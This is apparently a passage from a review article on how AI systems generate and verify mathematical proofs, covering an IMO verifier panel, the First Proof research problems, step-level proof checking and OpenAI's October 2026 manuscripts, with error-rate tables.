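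If a round ends without an accepted proof, the system takes up to 16 of the best-ranked proofs, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and has the models write 192 revisions. The search ends after the first round in which the panel accepts a proof, or after eight rounds at most. Each version can contribute one finalist. All three versions then score every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the finalist with the highest average over its 48 scores.

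If the panel accepts no proof, the system still submits its best-ranked one, so the 16-vote rule determines only when the search stops. Submitting an unaccepted proof is sensible at the IMO, where a worthless proof and a blank page both score 0. To make the system abstain, a developer would have to withhold proofs that the panel had not accepted.

### Thirty points from the official graders

The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. Four of its six proofs earned the full seven points each, but those for Problems 3 and 6 earned only one each. Its verifiers had put the total at about 32, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6.

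This overestimate came from slightly too generous scores on two proofs that the verifiers had already marked down, not from a false acceptance. The internal total scales the best average verdict on each problem to seven points, so the four unanimously approved proofs count for 28. That leaves about 4 of the 14 points for Problems 3 and 6, where the graders gave 2. The searches on those two problems also ran until the deadline, which the procedure allows only when no proof has all 16 votes. The graders gave all four accepted proofs full marks.

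After the contest, a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the leading proofs and also gave them about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a "shared blind spot" of model judges rather than to noise in their own verifier. Agreement between models from different companies supports this explanation, but two points on two problems are weak evidence. Neither the verifiers nor the jury had the official marking scheme, so they may give more partial credit than IMO graders do.

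The search on Problem 6 continued past the deadline and, after almost eight and a half hours, produced a better proof. A separate panel of mathematicians gave it 4 points out of 7, again without the official marking scheme. The verifiers had scored this proof above the submitted one but had not accepted it, which fits the mathematicians' grade.

### What unanimity costs

Four accepted proofs are too few to establish how much to trust the panel. If only half of all accepted proofs were correct, four chosen at random would still all be correct one time in sixteen.

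For a larger test, Moshkov and colleagues collected 300 proofs from a run on 30 olympiad-level problems. They took all 25 proofs the panel had accepted and 275 it had not. The jury of three outside models supplied the reference grades, and only proofs that received 7 points counted as correct. The published error rates imply a total of 123 correct proofs and the counts in the table.

| Judges | Votes of 1 required | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Incorrect proofs accepted (of 177) | Share of accepted proofs that were correct |
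|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 | 63% |
| Reinforcement-trained version | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 | 67% |
| Imitation-trained version | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 | 83% |
| Both trained versions (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 21 | 2 | 91% |

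The sample contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these percentages are useful for comparing the rules but not for predicting how often an accepted proof would be right elsewhere.

The 16-vote rule rejects 81% of the correct proofs. In this system that mostly adds time, because a rejected proof usually stays in the queue for revision and can still become the final submission. Accepting an incorrect proof does more harm, because it ends the search. Lowering the requirement from 16 votes to 14 accepts 27 more correct proofs and 28 more incorrect ones.

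One of the two incorrect proofs that the panel accepted lost one point for a minor formality. The other received 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a result that a counterexample refutes. All 24 judgments from the three versions had given this proof full marks. If each judgment independently had a 50% chance of missing the error, all 24 would miss it about once in 17 million cases. Asking the same models again reduces random slips but can't catch an error that they consistently overlook.

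The jury caught this error, so judges from other companies can catch errors that more votes from Nemotron cannot. But the test treats the jury's grades as the truth, so accepting a proof with an error the jury missed would count as correct.

### No direct test of the missing term

Moshkov and colleagues did not train a second model with the self-assessment term restored. Their closest test of the term's effect was a run in which each version worked alone on the 30 problems, writing proofs and judging each one up to 64 times. It accepted a proof only if at least 60 judgments were usable and all of those were favourable.

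| Version working alone | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's points for accepted proofs | Jury's points for all 30 problems (of 210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 23 | 145 of 161 | 162 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 23 | 152 of 161 | 180 |
| Imitation-trained | 21 | 147 of 147 | 165 |

The reinforcement-trained version had no reward for grading itself, yet most of the proofs it accepted were good. A model can therefore check its own proofs fairly well without such a reward, at least in a separate pass with dozens of votes. The imitation-trained version had learned from more than 236,000 judgments, and the jury marked down none of the proofs it accepted. Its practice in judging may explain the difference, but the two versions also differ in their data and training method.

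Reinforcement learning on proofs alone also made the model a stricter judge, but not a more accurate one. In the test with 300 proofs, the trained version accepted fewer incorrect proofs than the general release (22 compared with 56), but also fewer correct ones (44 compared with 95). Overall, it judged 199 proofs correctly, compared with 216 for the general release. These figures don't measure the single grade that a writer gives its own proof, which is what the DeepSeek reward trains.

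### Ten problems from current research

Research mathematics is a harder test, because the problems are new to the models and only specialists can judge the proofs. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas (auxiliary results) from larger works. They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each answer, and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February 2026. They set no formal grading scheme and wrote that the questions should not count as a benchmark. According to Scientific American, AI models could produce confident proofs for every problem in the group's own tests, but only two of the proofs were correct.

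OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an unreleased model's attempts at all ten problems. The company judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. It had also believed its proof for Problem 2, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' comments and further analysis by mathematicians.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt. Aletheia is a research agent that runs on the company's Gemini models, and the team ran two versions, A and B, with different base models. In the table, "claimed" means that OpenAI thought the proof was probably correct. The verdicts on Aletheia come from experts the team consulted.

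| Problem | OpenAI's model | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attempted, not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Attempted, not claimed | No answer | Removed by a final check |
| 4 | Claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Claimed | Correct | Misread the problem |
| 6 | Claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | Attempted, not claimed | Critically flawed | Correct |
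| 8 | Attempted, not claimed | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) |
| 9 | Claimed | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Claimed | Correct | Correct |

People helped produce both results. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts at some problems. Feng and colleagues did not intervene while Aletheia worked, but they used their own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem.

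That choice improves Aletheia's record considerably. Its preferred answers cover six problems, and most experts accepted all six. But the two versions together delivered 12 answers, and the experts accepted nine, a conditional accuracy of 75%. Two of the six proofs from version A were unacceptable.

### Where Aletheia's abstentions came from

OpenAI's model answered every problem, so people had to separate the good proofs from the bad ones. Aletheia left some problems unanswered, but its abstentions came from the procedure around the model, in which one component writes a proof and another checks it. On the unanswered problems, the agent either returned "No solution found" or exceeded the time limit. Feng and colleagues do not separate these two outcomes, although a timeout reflects the computing budget and not necessarily doubt about an answer.

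Given a further prompt, Gemini 3 Deep Think then reviewed each finished proof and labeled it correct, fixable or wrong. This review removed version B's proof for Problem 3. It also labeled version A's proof for Problem 7 fixable and rewrote it, but experts still found a critical flaw in the rewritten proof. The other two answers that the experts did not accept had been labeled correct.

Feng and colleagues call this filtering a key design principle and suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solved problems for greater accuracy. They describe no training that rewards abstention, so Aletheia's record is not evidence for or against it. The filtering may also have reduced coverage somewhat, since OpenAI's model produced proofs that are likely correct for two of the four problems that Aletheia left unanswered.

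Expert verdicts were not completely stable either. Three experts approved version A's proof for Problem 8 after a quick reading, but the verdict changed to inadequate after a closer look. The team first guessed that version B's proof for Problem 7 was wrong but later found it correct. The seven experts agreed about the mathematics in version B's proof for Problem 8 but disagreed about whether its sketchy steps needed more than minor revisions. Some experts also had ties to Google.

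### Blind refereeing in the second round

The organisers controlled a second round, in June 2026, more closely. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. About 30 specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed at most minor revisions.

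The four systems returned 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and the missing one was due to a technical failure. So none of them abstained, even on Problem 4, where no system made substantial progress. The failure affected ProofCouncil, an agent from an academic team. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the agent had repeated timeouts from OpenAI's servers. Referees passed six of the agent's other solutions and rejected two.

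The referees also noticed that many solutions set out the routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A judge who reads such a proof as a whole may mistake the detail for rigour.

### Checking each step of a research proof

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tried to prevent this mistake by making an agent justify every step. The agent, based on OpenAI's Codex 5.4, splits a proof into small deductions and marks each one as open. It then expands each deduction, separating facts established earlier in the proof from facts taken from the literature.

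The agent marks a step as verified only when its expansion is complete and every outside fact has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step as flawed only when it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and it must then confirm that error. Failing to justify a step is not enough to mark it as flawed, but the agent accepts the whole proof only if every step is verified, and it rejects the proof after five attempts without progress. This behavior comes from instructions rather than training, as does Aletheia's filtering.

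Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from the first round of First Proof. Eleven were valid: nine from Aletheia and two from OpenAI (for Problems 4 and 6). The ten invalid proofs included OpenAI's withdrawn proof for Problem 2 and version A's flawed proof for Problem 7. For an invalid proof, the judge also had to locate an error. The results are averages over three runs.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
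|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs, including the one for Problem 7 that the other three judges had accepted. But its total is no higher than that of the simpler sentence-by-sentence check, which accepted one more valid proof. The evidence supports checking proofs in small pieces more clearly than it supports the agent's stricter rules. Ten invalid proofs are also a small sample, since a judge that accepted invalid proofs 10% of the time would still reject all ten about 35% of the time.

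The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. The two proofs for Problem 10 divide by quantities that could be zero as the problem is worded, though specialists assume they are positive. The verifier trained on Lean's labels may similarly flag steps that human mathematicians consider obvious. An author could repair such a proof by adding a sentence, so the rejection helps show what needs clarifying but is misleading as a judgment of the mathematics.

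Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could judge all 21 proofs correctly from a single prompt that asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". He suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussions of the First Proof problems. He discarded runs of his own system whose logs showed exposure to such material, but nobody can tell from the logs what a model had already learned. Proofs not yet discussed in public would make a cleaner test.

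### OpenAI's October manuscripts

By October 2026, models had written far more proofs than a small group of referees could check. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that month. They cover 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results, but about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

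If each family settles one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems attempted. So there was some selection, but the totals don't show how much of it came from the model recognising its own failures.

Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14. Together these are about 2% of the release, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because carefully refereeing hundreds of research papers takes much longer than a few days.

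An early check with another AI system suggests errors may be much more common. Liu and his collaborators developed OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real. Running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 manuscripts from the release, and OpenAI's internal model had missed all of these mistakes. But the comparison comes from OSVerify's developers, and a mistake in a manuscript doesn't necessarily invalidate its main result.

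In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a much smaller set of results, and Liu notes that all ten came with Lean proofs. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Critics disputed whether it did when OpenAI released a Lean-checked result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September. Readers of the October manuscripts have to make the same comparison for results with Lean proofs and check the entire argument for the rest.
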